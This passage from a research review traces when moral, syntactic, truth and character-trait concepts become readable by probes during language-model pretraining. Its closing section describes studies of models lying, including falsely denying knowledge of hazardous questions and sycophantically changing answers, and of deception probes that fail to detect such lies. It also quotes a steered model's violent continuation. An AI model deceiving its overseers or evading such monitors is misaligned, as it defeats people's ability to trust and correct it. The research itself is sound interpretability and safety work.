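The transfer score is a better test of moral meaning in context. It is the probe's accuracy on the one type of sentence pair, out of four, that was left out of its training. At the end of pretraining, the transfer score was 84.8%, against 59.8% for word counts. It was 81% even on the type where word counts are least useful, for which the floor is 57%.

The transfer score rose from 55% at step 0 to 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and 82% by step 9,000, then barely changed. The best layers for encoding the distinction settled at 8 to 10, in the middle of the network.

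Comparing the transfer curve with the moral-word curve gives much better evidence of an order than the onsets do, because the comparison doesn't depend on a threshold. The moral-word probe had made 40 to 47% of its total gain over the run by step 1,000 (the paper gives two slightly different accuracies for that checkpoint) and 97% by step 4,000. The transfer score had made 42% of its gain by step 2,000 and 96% by step 9,000. Moral context therefore took about twice as much text as moral words to reach each level.

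How far context lags behind sentiment is less certain. Transfer passed 70% by step 3,000, but the ordinary probe on the same pairs took until step 5,000. This may be because the probe's score averages over layers that never encode the distinction well. Going by the transfer result, context appears only one checkpoint after sentiment.

If the probe transfers only because it tracks how pleasant the deciding words are, the study has measured sentiment twice, once with strong words such as "terrible" and once with mild ones such as "unwelcome", and the model learned the strong words first. Applying the sentiment probe to the harder moral pairs would be a simple test.

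### Syntax comes early in other studies

Syntax comes last in the OLMo 2 run, but it appears early in several studies of Pythia. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia and two sets of average activations, one for sentences that share their syntax and one for sentences that share their meaning. The part of the activations that the syntactic averages account for had grown greatly by step 512 (1.1 billion tokens) and peaked much earlier than the semantic part, which built up slowly in the middle layers. The method counts anything the two sets of averages have in common as syntax, which inflates the syntactic part, though it is less clear that this would change the timing.

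*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports a similar result from the behaviour of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, which learned the form of constructions such as "let alone" before it learned what they imply.

A third study, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), followed 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models and found no clear gap in either direction. None of the concepts is moral or emotional, but the study controls for vocabulary more carefully than most by subtracting each probe's score on a control task with arbitrary labels.

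It also measures when training is acting on a concept. The gradient of the loss at an activation indicates which small changes to that activation would most improve the model's predictions. Suppose the directions for a concept span 16 of the residual stream's 2,048 dimensions. Random directions would capture 16/2,048 of the gradient's squared length, or about 0.8%. If the concept's directions capture 3.1%, they have four times the random share, which gives a score of log₂ 4 = 2. Subtracting the same score for the control task gives what Wang, Mallinar and colleagues call Concept Energy:

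Concept Energy = log₂(share ÷ random share) for the real task − the same for the control task

This quantity peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 (0.1 to 2.1 billion tokens) for most of the concepts with class labels, including grammatical ones, such as parts of speech, and semantic ones, such as types of name and broad classes of noun. The frequencies of single tokens and token pairs stood out sooner, from about step 16. The first clear peak came before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 11 of the 12 concepts in the 410-million-parameter model and 9 of the 12 in the 1-billion-parameter model. A probe may therefore detect a concept some time after training has begun to shape it.

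These results can all be right, because "syntax" covers tasks of very different difficulty. A word alone often determines its part of speech, but detecting that "finished" and "the" have been swapped requires relating words to each other. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which matches a model's features across checkpoints, shows a similar progression within grammar. Between 1 and 4 billion training tokens, the features that the 1-billion-weight Pythia relied on for grammatical judgements responded to particular tokens or to irregular forms such as "women". By 4 billion tokens, the model relied more on features for whole classes, such as nouns that denote groups of people.

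### Five trustworthiness concepts in Amber

*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains the largest set of checkpoint probes on safety-related concepts. It covers five concepts at all 360 checkpoints of Amber. For each concept, the researchers trained a separate probe for each of the 32 layers at each checkpoint, using the activation of each example's last token. This makes 11,520 probes per concept.

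| Concept | Examples | What the probe has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | questions from TruthfulQA, each joined to an answer | true and false answers |
| Toxicity | ToxiGen statements about 13 minority groups | toxic and benign statements |
| Privacy | ConfAIde scenarios, with more written by GPT-4 | texts that do and do not violate privacy |
| Fairness | StereoSet sentences | stereotypes and other statements |
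| Robustness | sentences from film reviews | originals and copies with random changes of upper and lower case |

For all five concepts, accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated for the rest of it. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. A shorter replication on the first 7-billion-weight OLMo showed the same pattern. Qian and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves but don't give an onset for each concept or say which came first.

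The Amber checkpoints are poorly suited to finding the order in which early concepts appear, because the first falls at about 3.5 billion tokens. On OLMo 2, the moral-word probe had already passed 70% by that point, and the sentiment probe was about to. Qian and colleagues met the same limitation when they estimated how strongly each layer's activations depend on those of the first layer, which stand in for the input. They expected this dependence to rise and then fall, but in the published checkpoints it only fell. When they retrained the model from random weights on the first chunk of data and saved checkpoints more often, they found the rise, which means at least some of the early development was over before the first public checkpoint.

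The study reports no word-count baseline and no control task, and the five datasets probably need them to different degrees. ToxiGen's toxic statements are mostly implicit, so offensive words are less useful for identifying them. The robustness dataset probably needs these checks most, because its random capitals break common words into unusual tokens, which even an untrained network could probably detect. (The paper gives the share of altered letters as 5% in one place and 20% in another.) A high score on that dataset shows that the model registers odd typing, but has little to do with whether the model can handle it. Even if the five curves rose at different times, the differences could come from the datasets.

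### How the moral directions relate to each other

A concept's representation can keep changing after probes can detect it. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the six on the same OLMo 2 checkpoints and compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

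| Step | Mean cosine between the six directions | Mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96 to 98% |

The six directions first move closer together, as if the model were forming a general representation of moral content, and then slowly move apart. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that this arrangement settles before accuracy does, but the lead is slight. By step 2,000, the cosine similarity between the directions had completed 89% of its rise to the peak, and accuracy had completed 78% of its rise to 97%.

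Noise may also account for part of the rise. Each probe fits 2,049 parameters to 32 sentence pairs. At step 0 the probes perform at chance and their directions are close to random. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the low cosine at the start doesn't show that the untrained model represents care and fairness separately. As the probes improve, their directions become less random, which would raise the cosines even if the true angles never changed. The measurement is also sensitive to the probes' random seed. An earlier version of the analysis didn't fix the seed, and the cosine appeared to jump at every multiple of 5,000 steps.

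To test whether the shared part is specifically moral, Reblitz-Richardson computed directions for six other concepts in the finished model: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their mean cosine was 0.013, against about 0.26 for the moral foundations, so six probes built this way do not always share a direction. But these six concepts have little to do with each other. Six kinds of emotion would be a fairer comparison, because they are related, as the six moral foundations are. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the shared part may be emotional charge. If it is, the rise in the first 5,000 steps reflects the development of sentiment as much as that of morality.

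The moral foundations themselves do not appear in a reliable order. The probe for authority first scored 100% at step 1,000, those for care and fairness at step 2,000, and the other three at step 3,000. But each test set had only 16 sentences, and at step 1,000 the authority probe classified just two more sentences correctly than the care probe.

Evidence from other model families is consistent with moral directions forming during pretraining, but it doesn't show when they form. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with their post-trained versions. They computed directions for five moral foundations from short scenarios and tested them on Reddit posts. In every base model, all five directions separated moral text from a baseline about social convention with an AUROC above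 0.55. This is a low threshold, and they measured each model at the layer that gave the best separation. Post-training made some foundations easier to separate and others harder. For example, care became easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B, while all five foundations became harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B.

### The concept and the kind of test

Moral meaning is the only concept in the OLMo 2 run with both a test that a single word can settle and a test that depends on context. It appeared in the single-word test first, which is the firmest result here, although it comes from one small model and one set of sentences. The sentiment pairs test only words, and many of the syntax pairs test only how words combine. Sentiment and context-dependent moral meaning therefore differ in both the concept and the kind of test, and the kind of test alone may explain why sentiment appears first.

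Negation could separate them. A dataset could label "good" and "not bad" as positive, and "bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word would then occur equally often under both labels, so a classifier that added up evidence from single words would score 50%. If a sentiment probe passed this test at about the same time as a probe passed the moral-context test, the order in OLMo 2 would reflect difficulty, with single words coming before combinations whatever the subject. If the sentiment probe passed much earlier, that would be evidence that sentiment does come first.

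## When does a model begin to separate true statements from false ones?

When no single word predicts whether a statement is true, as in Bao and colleagues' sentences about animals, a model can separate true statements from false ones only by combining the words and comparing the result with what it has learned about the world. Evidence from two model families suggests that truth becomes readable within the first tens of billions of training tokens and keeps getting clearer through most of training. It is harder to establish whether truth becomes readable later than sentiment does.

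### What a truth probe reads

A truth probe usually reads the activation at a statement's last token, which is often the full stop. It should score "The city of Paris is in France." above "The city of Paris is in Japan." The model only has to process the two sentences differently, without stating whether either is true.

The labels describe the world, but the model learns only from text during pretraining. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) therefore describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with most of the training data. If most web pages named the wrong city as a country's capital, a truth direction would probably classify that error as true. Marks and Tegmark avoid this problem by using only uncontroversial statements, so their results can't show whether a model follows the facts or most of its training data when the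 two conflict.

A statement can also agree with the training text and still be improbable. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model gives the statement, so a probe could do well on them by tracking probability alone. With negated statements, the correlation is −0.63. For example, the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. A probe that classifies both kinds of statement correctly must use something other than probability.

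### Recall and truth in Pythia

Ravfogel and colleagues used a probe to track how the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model separates true from false statements across 15 training checkpoints. The statements come from CounterFact, a dataset of simple claims such as which language a person speaks. Each input joins four statements, and the probe classifies whether the first three are all true or all false. Three false statements give the probe several errors to detect, so its scores are not comparable with those for single statements.

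They also measured recall and the entropy gap. Recall is how often the model's top prediction completes the final statement correctly. The entropy gap is how much more uncertain the model's prediction of the final word is after a false context than after a true one.

| Step | Tokens | Recall of facts | Probe AUROC | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.383 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
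| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 43.5% | 0.648 | 0.217 |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 42 billion | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 168 billion | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

The probe first beats chance somewhere between 2.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. Its score of 0.383 at step 0 is probably an accident of the sample or the train-test split, since an untrained network should not systematically rank false contexts above true ones. If chance can move scores this far, 0.587 would be weak evidence on its own, but the later scores confirm the rise. The low scores up to step 1,000 also suggest that the examples contain no easy word cues.

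This curve has no natural onset, so the point at which the model begins to separate true statements from false ones depends on the threshold chosen. With a threshold of 0.6, that point is step 5,000, or 10.5 billion tokens. With 0.7 it is 42 billion tokens, and with 0.8 it is 126 billion.

Recall and the probe improve almost together. By step 5,000, recall has reached 50% of its final value, and the probe has made 45% of its final gain over chance. By step 20,000, the figures are 75% and 77%. Ravfogel and colleagues think these results resemble a two-phase process, in which the model first memorises facts and then learns to separate true from false, but they acknowledge that the probe improves well before recall levels off. The best evidence for a separate later phase is the entropy gap, which widens by almost a quarter after step 80,000, while recall rises only from 82% to 88%.

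Each fact could still go through the phases in order, even if the averages don't show it. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap in the averages because training keeps introducing new facts, so at any checkpoint the model has memorised some and not others. Researchers could test this by probing each checkpoint only on facts that the model has recalled for some time.

### Why predicting text might produce a truth direction

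Pretraining data does not label statements as true or false. Ravfogel and colleagues explain the truth direction with the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to appear on a page that contains the claim that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that represents the first claim it reads as false can therefore better predict the rest of the page.

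The hypothesis builds on *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, in which Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that truthful and untruthful writers leave recognisable features in their text, from which a model can infer what kind of writer it is imitating. Before a model generated an answer, they could predict from its activations whether the answer would be truthful. They also found that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful on other topics. Ravfogel and colleagues drop the assumption that the two kinds of writer use different words, so they have to explain how a model could detect falsehood from the facts alone.

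Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weak. They used MAVEN-FACT, a collection of news articles in which annotators labelled how certain each event is. About 2.1% of the events with definite labels are "certainly false". Two events from the same article are both labelled false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. In "the talks did not take place", the talks are labelled false even though the sentence may well be true. The result therefore shows that events reported as not having happened cluster in articles, but it doesn't show that false claims do.

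### The toy model, step by step

To find out whether co-occurrence is enough to produce a truth direction, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small transformer on artificial data. Each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. A true example would be

France's capital – Paris – Churchill's nationality – British.

With probability ρ, both attributes are correct; otherwise, the generator draws both at random. The truth of the opening pair therefore determines whether the final attribute will be correct. The main experiment uses 512 subjects, 512 attributes, a ρ of 0.99, and a one-layer transformer with a single attention head.

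The model memorises the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that point it gives the correct final attribute a probability of nearly 1, even when the opening pair is false and the final attribute is therefore random. A linear probe can't yet tell true examples from false ones. It abruptly becomes able to at about 7,500 batches, after the model has trained on roughly a million examples, only about 10,000 of them false. At around the same time, the model becomes less confident in the memorised answer when the opening pair is false.

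A simplified version of the model, with fixed embeddings and fixed attention, shows how this can work. Its layer learns two operations. For a subject, it subtracts that subject's vector and adds the vector of its memorised attribute. For an attribute, it adds the vector of the subject it belongs to and subtracts its own. Attention averages the results over the two tokens. If all the weights are equal, the pairs "France's capital – Paris" and "France's capital – Rome" give

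true: ½(−France + Paris) + ½(France − Paris) = 0

false: ½(−France + Paris) + ½(Italy − Rome), which does not cancel.

Suppose all these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The false result then also has length 1, since four perpendicular parts of length ½ give √(4 × ¼) = 1. The residual stream also contains a vector for the current token and one for its position, each of length 1 and perpendicular to everything else. The total length is therefore √2 (about 1.41) for the true pair and √3 (about 1.73) for the false one.

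A linear probe can't use this difference directly. Before normalisation, the activation is a sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute, so the same holds for any linear score:

score(France, Paris) + score(Italy, Rome) = score(France, Rome) + score(Italy, Paris)

If both true pairs scored above a cut-off and both false pairs below it, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible.

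Normalisation makes the true and false pairs linearly separable. Transformers routinely rescale activations to a standard length, which in this simplified model means dividing each vector by its own length. Before this division, the position component was 1 for both true and false pairs. Afterwards it is 1/1.41 = 0.71 for true pairs and 1/1.73 = 0.58 for false ones, so a probe that uses only this component, with a cut-off of 0.64, separates them perfectly.

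The same normalization step also adjusts the model's confidence. The vector is shorter after a true subject-attribute pair, so dividing by its length enlarges the remaining components, including the one that favours the correct final attribute. After a false pair, the memorised attributes of the two subjects score equally, and the prediction is less certain.

In the version that also learns its embeddings and attention, the pattern of additions and subtractions partly disappears, but the probe still needs normalisation to work. If every training example is true, this version learns to ignore the opening pair and never develops a truth direction.

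### How much the model gains by encoding truth

The gain in prediction can be calculated exactly for the toy data when the number of attributes, A, is large. Consider a model that has memorised every fact but ignores the opening pair. Its best strategy is to give the correct final attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ over all A attributes. Its loss is −log ρ on a true example and log A − log(1 − ρ) on a false one. The average is

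−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log A.

A model that detects whether the opening pair is true has no loss on true examples. On false ones it can only guess, which costs log A, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) log A. Subtracting this gives the saving:

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This reduction in loss is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. With logarithms to base 2, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit per example when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 0.99, it is 0.081 bits, about a twelfth of the maximum. The rare false examples account for 0.066 of those bits, because the loss on each one falls by 6.6 bits once the model stops predicting the memorised answer.

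Training should favor the direction less when the saving is smaller, and in the toy experiments the direction does appear later as ρ rises. It still appears at ρ = 0.999, where the saving is only 0.011 bits. Ravfogel and colleagues have no theory that predicts the delay, so the formula shows why a truth direction is useful but not when it will appear.

Separating true statements from false ones may help prediction far less in ordinary text than in the toy data, where the truth of the two pairs always matches. If we take the co-occurrence in the news articles at face value, knowing one event's label reduces uncertainty about another's by only about 0.0003 bits. If the labels matched perfectly and the rate of false events stayed the same, the reduction would be 0.15 bits. The evidence can add up over the many statements in a long document, but a model that learned from such weak evidence would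 probably need much more text than the toy model did.

### What carries over to real models

Parts of the account also hold outside the toy setting. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small conventional transformers on pairs of CounterFact sentences that were either both true or both false, the models again memorised first and separated true from false later. These models learned one kind of fact at a time, so the results do not show whether a single direction would separate true from false across several kinds.

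Llama 3 8B, which was trained on ordinary text, is also sensitive to false context. It gives the correct ending of a sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction to its activations tends to restore some of that probability. The co-occurrence hypothesis predicts this behavior, but a model could also imitate the reliability of its context for other reasons, such as having learned to continue any pattern in its prompt.

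Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that the toy model's mechanism, normalisation, makes true and false statements linearly separable in Pythia-6.9B. The signal there builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model shows that co-occurrence can produce a truth direction and offers one way this could happen, but large models probably do it differently. We can't use its delay of several thousand batches to predict when a truth direction will appear in them.

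### A million labels on OLMo 3

The most careful measurements of how models represent truth during pretraining come from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of Washington. Wu and Wei built minimal pairs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the version ending in "United States Marine Corps" is false. Each false ending is the true ending for some other subject, so it is always the right type of answer.

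The dataset has up to a million training labels and covers 37 relations, such as place of birth or political party. With so many labels, a probe might learn which names go together, but Wu and Wei tested theirs on relations absent from its training data. They report probe error, which is 1 minus the AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

| Stage of OLMo 3 | Error, 7 billion weights | Error, 32 billion weights |
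|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.286 (step 10,000) | 0.177 (step 15,000) |
| End of the first stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of the second stage | 0.105 | – |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Final post-trained model | 0.096 | 0.062 |

Step 10,000 of the 7-billion-weight model falls at 42 billion tokens, 0.7% of the way through the first stage, which ends at step 1,413,814 according to the checkpoints listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). If the probe started at chance, it had already made about 60% of its first-stage gain by this step. The larger model had made about 80% of its gain by its earliest tested checkpoint. These checkpoints are too late to show when the rise began, but they show that it was fast at first and then slow.

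Mid-training, the second stage, cut the smaller model's error by 30%, an unexpectedly large drop for a stage with only about 3% as many steps as the first. This brought its error level with that of the 32-billion-weight model at the end of the first stage. One possible cause is better text. Another is that developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero at this point, which could make existing knowledge easier to read without adding any. The results are consistent with both explanations, but they show that the amount of text is a poor guide to how clearly a model represents truth.

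The error also depends on the number of labels. For the released 7-billion-weight base model, it is 0.21 with 1,000 labels, almost twice the error with a million. Wu and Wei found that small models need more labels. Using a larger probe that reads every layer and token, they needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to the best achievable error on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, but only 240 on the one with 72 billion. The number of labels may therefore matter most at early checkpoints, if those resemble small models.

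Across the seven Qwen2.5 models, the larger probe's error with a million labels falls from 0.18 in the smallest to 0.056 in the largest. It follows a power law:

error ≈ 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Here N is the number of weights in billions. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. The same formula, with different constants, fits the other four families tested. In OLMo 3, each doubling multiplies the error by 0.89.

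Much of the improvement with size and training may come from models knowing more facts. Wu and Wei deliberately included obscure subjects, and a model that has learned nothing about Bruce Darnell can't tell whether he served in the Army or the Marines. A truth direction could exist from early in training and apply to more statements as the model learns more facts. A later section on data frequency covers how often a model has to see a fact in training before it can recall it.

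For some pairs, an educated guess is also enough to pick the true statement. In one, the true statement gives Hindi as the original language of the film *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* and the false one gives Korean, which the title alone makes unlikely. For the relation "given name", a simple classifier without access to the model's activations reaches an AUROC of 0.85. A probe's success on such pairs shows that the model represents plausibility, which probes may be able to detect earlier in pretraining than the facts themselves.

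### One label, several directions

A truth direction found with one kind of statement does not always separate true from false statements of another kind. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four fully trained assistant models, using nine tasks that ranged from simple facts about cities to arithmetic with three operations. Most of their detailed results concern the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers.

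A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" separates true from false nearly perfectly from layer 4. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe has an AUROC of about 0 between layers 4 and 10, so it ranks almost every true statement below the false ones. This reversal disappears in the middle layers. The early layers probably encode whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth in plain statements and reverses it in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark call this possible feature "close association" and saw a similar change across the layers of a LLaMA-2 model.

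Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler concluded that truth occupies two dimensions. A general direction separates true from false in any statement, and a second direction reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues build on this work in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) and find that the balance between the two depends on the layer. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounts for about a third. In later layers, the general direction accounts for the larger share.

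This makes it hard to tell when a model begins to represent truth during pretraining, because the Pythia and OLMo 3 studies both used affirmative statements. Their probes could have responded to association in early checkpoints and to truth in later ones, while the score rose smoothly. (Models can also switch during training between what is true and what merely sounds true, as a later section describes.) Researchers could check for this shift from association to truth by testing each checkpoint's probe on negated statements. An AUROC well below 0.5 would show that the model had learned association but not yet truth.

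True and false statements separate in deeper layers when the task is harder, and for some tasks they never separate cleanly. The truth of single sums becomes readable much later in the network than the truth of facts about cities, as does the truth of statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. At layer 25, a probe trained on these five-city statements reaches an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on a two-city version, which the model can solve without counting, scores only 0.57 on the five-city statements. The model therefore has information about the truth of the harder statements, but along a different direction from the one it uses for the easier version.

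When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before factual statements, the direction separating true from false statements was almost perpendicular to the one they found without the instruction. A base model at an early checkpoint may not respond to such instructions, so checkpoint studies should use plain statements and avoid comparing their directions with those from prompted assistants.

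A study that probes only one layer may also record a late onset because the concept first appeared in another layer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that truth probes are most accurate in the middle layers in every model and dataset it tested, while Wu and Wei's best layers in Qwen2.5 lie 64 to 80% of the way through the network.

### Does truth come later than valence?

Valence, or how positive or negative something is, is usually measured with sentiment probes. In Reblitz-Richardson's OLMo 2 run, the sentiment probe passed 70% accuracy at 4.2 billion tokens, while the Pythia truth probe needed between 21 and 42 billion to pass an AUROC of 0.7. This gap is only weak evidence that models represent valence before truth, because single words were enough to pass the sentiment test.

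Moral meaning in context is a better comparison for truth, because it also depends on how words combine and its probe was also tested on unfamiliar kinds of sentence. The 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 reached 82% accuracy on that test by about 19 billion tokens. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 had an AUROC of 0.71 for truth at 42 billion tokens, which corresponds to roughly 66% accuracy if the scores in each class follow normal curves of equal width. So the larger model, after about twice as much text, still separated true from false less accurately than the smaller one separated moral from immoral.

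This makes it likely that truth, as researchers have tested it, takes longer to become readable. It is weaker evidence about truth itself, because the moral sentences use common words and everyday situations, while the truth statements include obscure people and films. The two models also had different training data.

Comparisons within one model do not yet settle the order in which these concepts appear. Qian and colleagues probed Amber for both truth and toxicity but did not report when each first appeared. Reblitz-Richardson ran moral probes on the same OLMo 3 model in which Wu and Wei tracked truth, but used only 20 checkpoints over 1.4 million steps. That is too few to compare concepts that appear in the first few thousand steps.

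The layers where concepts are clearest don't reliably show the order in which a model learned them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, truthfulness is clearest in the middle layers, and sentiment and toxicity in later ones. If the model learned concepts in the order of its layers, it would learn truthfulness first, but the checkpoints suggest otherwise.

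In fully trained models, truth and valence may not be separate. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) computed a direction from models' value judgments and found that it was almost perfectly aligned with one for factual truth and highly aligned with one for the valence of words. If truth and valence shared one direction throughout training, asking which came first would make little sense. But the models in that study were making judgments, and the shared direction may represent agreement, the "yes" they are about to give. The paper's name for it, the Valence-Assent Axis, is consistent with this interpretation. Poulis and colleagues also found that an instruction to judge a statement changes the truth direction, so the same overlap may not exist when a model simply reads text.

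A fair test would measure valence and truth in the same training run, with the same number of labels. The negation dataset proposed earlier would work for valence. For truth, researchers could balance the words in the same way and use facts so common that the model recalls them early, such as the capitals of large countries. If truth still came later, they could repeat the comparison using only facts the model already recalled. If the delay disappeared, truth would lag because a model has to learn a fact before it can recognise a false version of it, whereas it can learn that "terrible" is negative from almost any text containing the word.

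## When do deception, sycophancy and other character traits appear?

OLMo 3 has directions for writing evil, sycophantic or rude characters after about 13 billion training tokens. It is unknown whether a model represents its own lies that early, because no published study appears to have tracked a lie or deception probe through pretraining. The character directions don't answer this, since a model can write dialogue for a dishonest character without lying itself.

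### False statements, lies and deceitful characters

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, and takes the model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. Under this definition, a model that names the wrong capital because it never learned the right one is mistaken rather than lying. Portraying a deceitful character differs from both, because a swindler in a story can still tell the truth about the weather.

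| What the probe should detect | What decides the label | Labelled data needed |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | the facts | true and false statements |
| A lie | what the model asserts without pressure | the model's own answers, with and without a reason to lie |
| A deceitful character | what the text depicts | texts that do and do not show the trait |

Role-play makes lies hard to label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked chat models to play characters such as a flat-earther who sincerely denies that the Earth is round. They define lying by the beliefs of the default assistant, the character a chat model plays unless assigned another, so the flat-earther's answer counts as a lie by the model. A base model has no default assistant. It can continue a post by a conspiracy theorist or a climate scientist, so researchers studying checkpoints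 would first have to decide whose beliefs determine what counts as a lie.

### Why a probe for one can miss the others

Al Zami and colleagues tested detectors on hazardous questions that a model could answer but often claimed it couldn't. Llama-3.3-70B replied "I do not know the answer" in 78 cases when it did know, and gave the same reply honestly in 112 cases. A probe trained on statements about cities is of little obvious use here, because the reply is about the model's knowledge and its wording is the same whether or not it is honest.

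A direction for deceitful characters also fails to separate lies from honest answers. The researchers computed it from eight deceptive and seven honest roles, and at one layer it ranked honest answers above lies, with an AUROC of 0.148 on the whole set. Adding roles that deny knowledge they have improved the ranking, but a direction built from the new roles alone flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether true or false. When the replies were identical, no persona direction at Llama's middle layer did better than random directions can.

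They had more success with a direction for knowledge. They had an AI assistant, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They put the same scripted denial after each question and took the difference between the two sets' mean activations. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

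Many deception probes also have a flaw in their training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) follows a recipe in which the same factual statement appears once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, so the label depends only on the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe of this type on Llama 3.3 70B, where it separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones with an AUROC of 0.86. When they placed both answers after the character's prompt, the score fell to 0.44, so the probe had mostly detected the prompt. Their own probe scored 0.98 in both tests. Its training data included questions where the instructions demanded a wrong answer, so the true answer was not always the obedient one.

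This matters even more for checkpoints, because a probe trained on "honest" and "deceptive" instructions could pass its threshold at step 0, as the harm probes did.

The closest evidence on timing comes from comparing base models with chat models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to a science or mathematics question to match a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The models therefore represent sycophantic lying more like ordinary falsehood before post-training than after it. This suggests that some of the relevant structure exists by the end of pretraining, but it can't show when it formed.

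To trace lying properly, researchers would need facts that each checkpoint already recalls, prompts that a base model can follow, and lies and honest answers with the same wording. The first requirement rules out the very start of training, since the Pythia model described earlier recalled almost no facts at 2.1 billion tokens.

### Character traits in OLMo 3

Portrayals are easier to trace, and one theory gives a reason to expect them early. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, directions for character traits should exist before post-training. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes such directions in finished chat models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for them in 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter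 OLMo 3, taken between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion training tokens.

The researchers studied four traits: evil (seeking to harm or manipulate people), sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave each checkpoint a description of a character called Alex and an unfinished situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. Half the descriptions gave Alex the trait and half gave Alex its opposite. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each continuation from 0 to 100 on how well it fit the intended character and on coherence, and the researchers kept those above 50 on both. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations over the generated words.

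Each vector was tested by adding it to the model's activations while the model continued 20 new situations with no character description. The added vector was 0.5 times the average activation length for three of the traits and 0.3 times for humour. At 21 billion tokens, the model's continuation about Alex's business competitors was harmless without steering, but with the evil vector it wrote "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them."

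The table shows how many points the judge's trait score changes when each model is steered with its own vector. Brackets mark changes that are not significant at the 5% level.

| Checkpoint | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion tokens | no vector | no vector | no vector | no vector |
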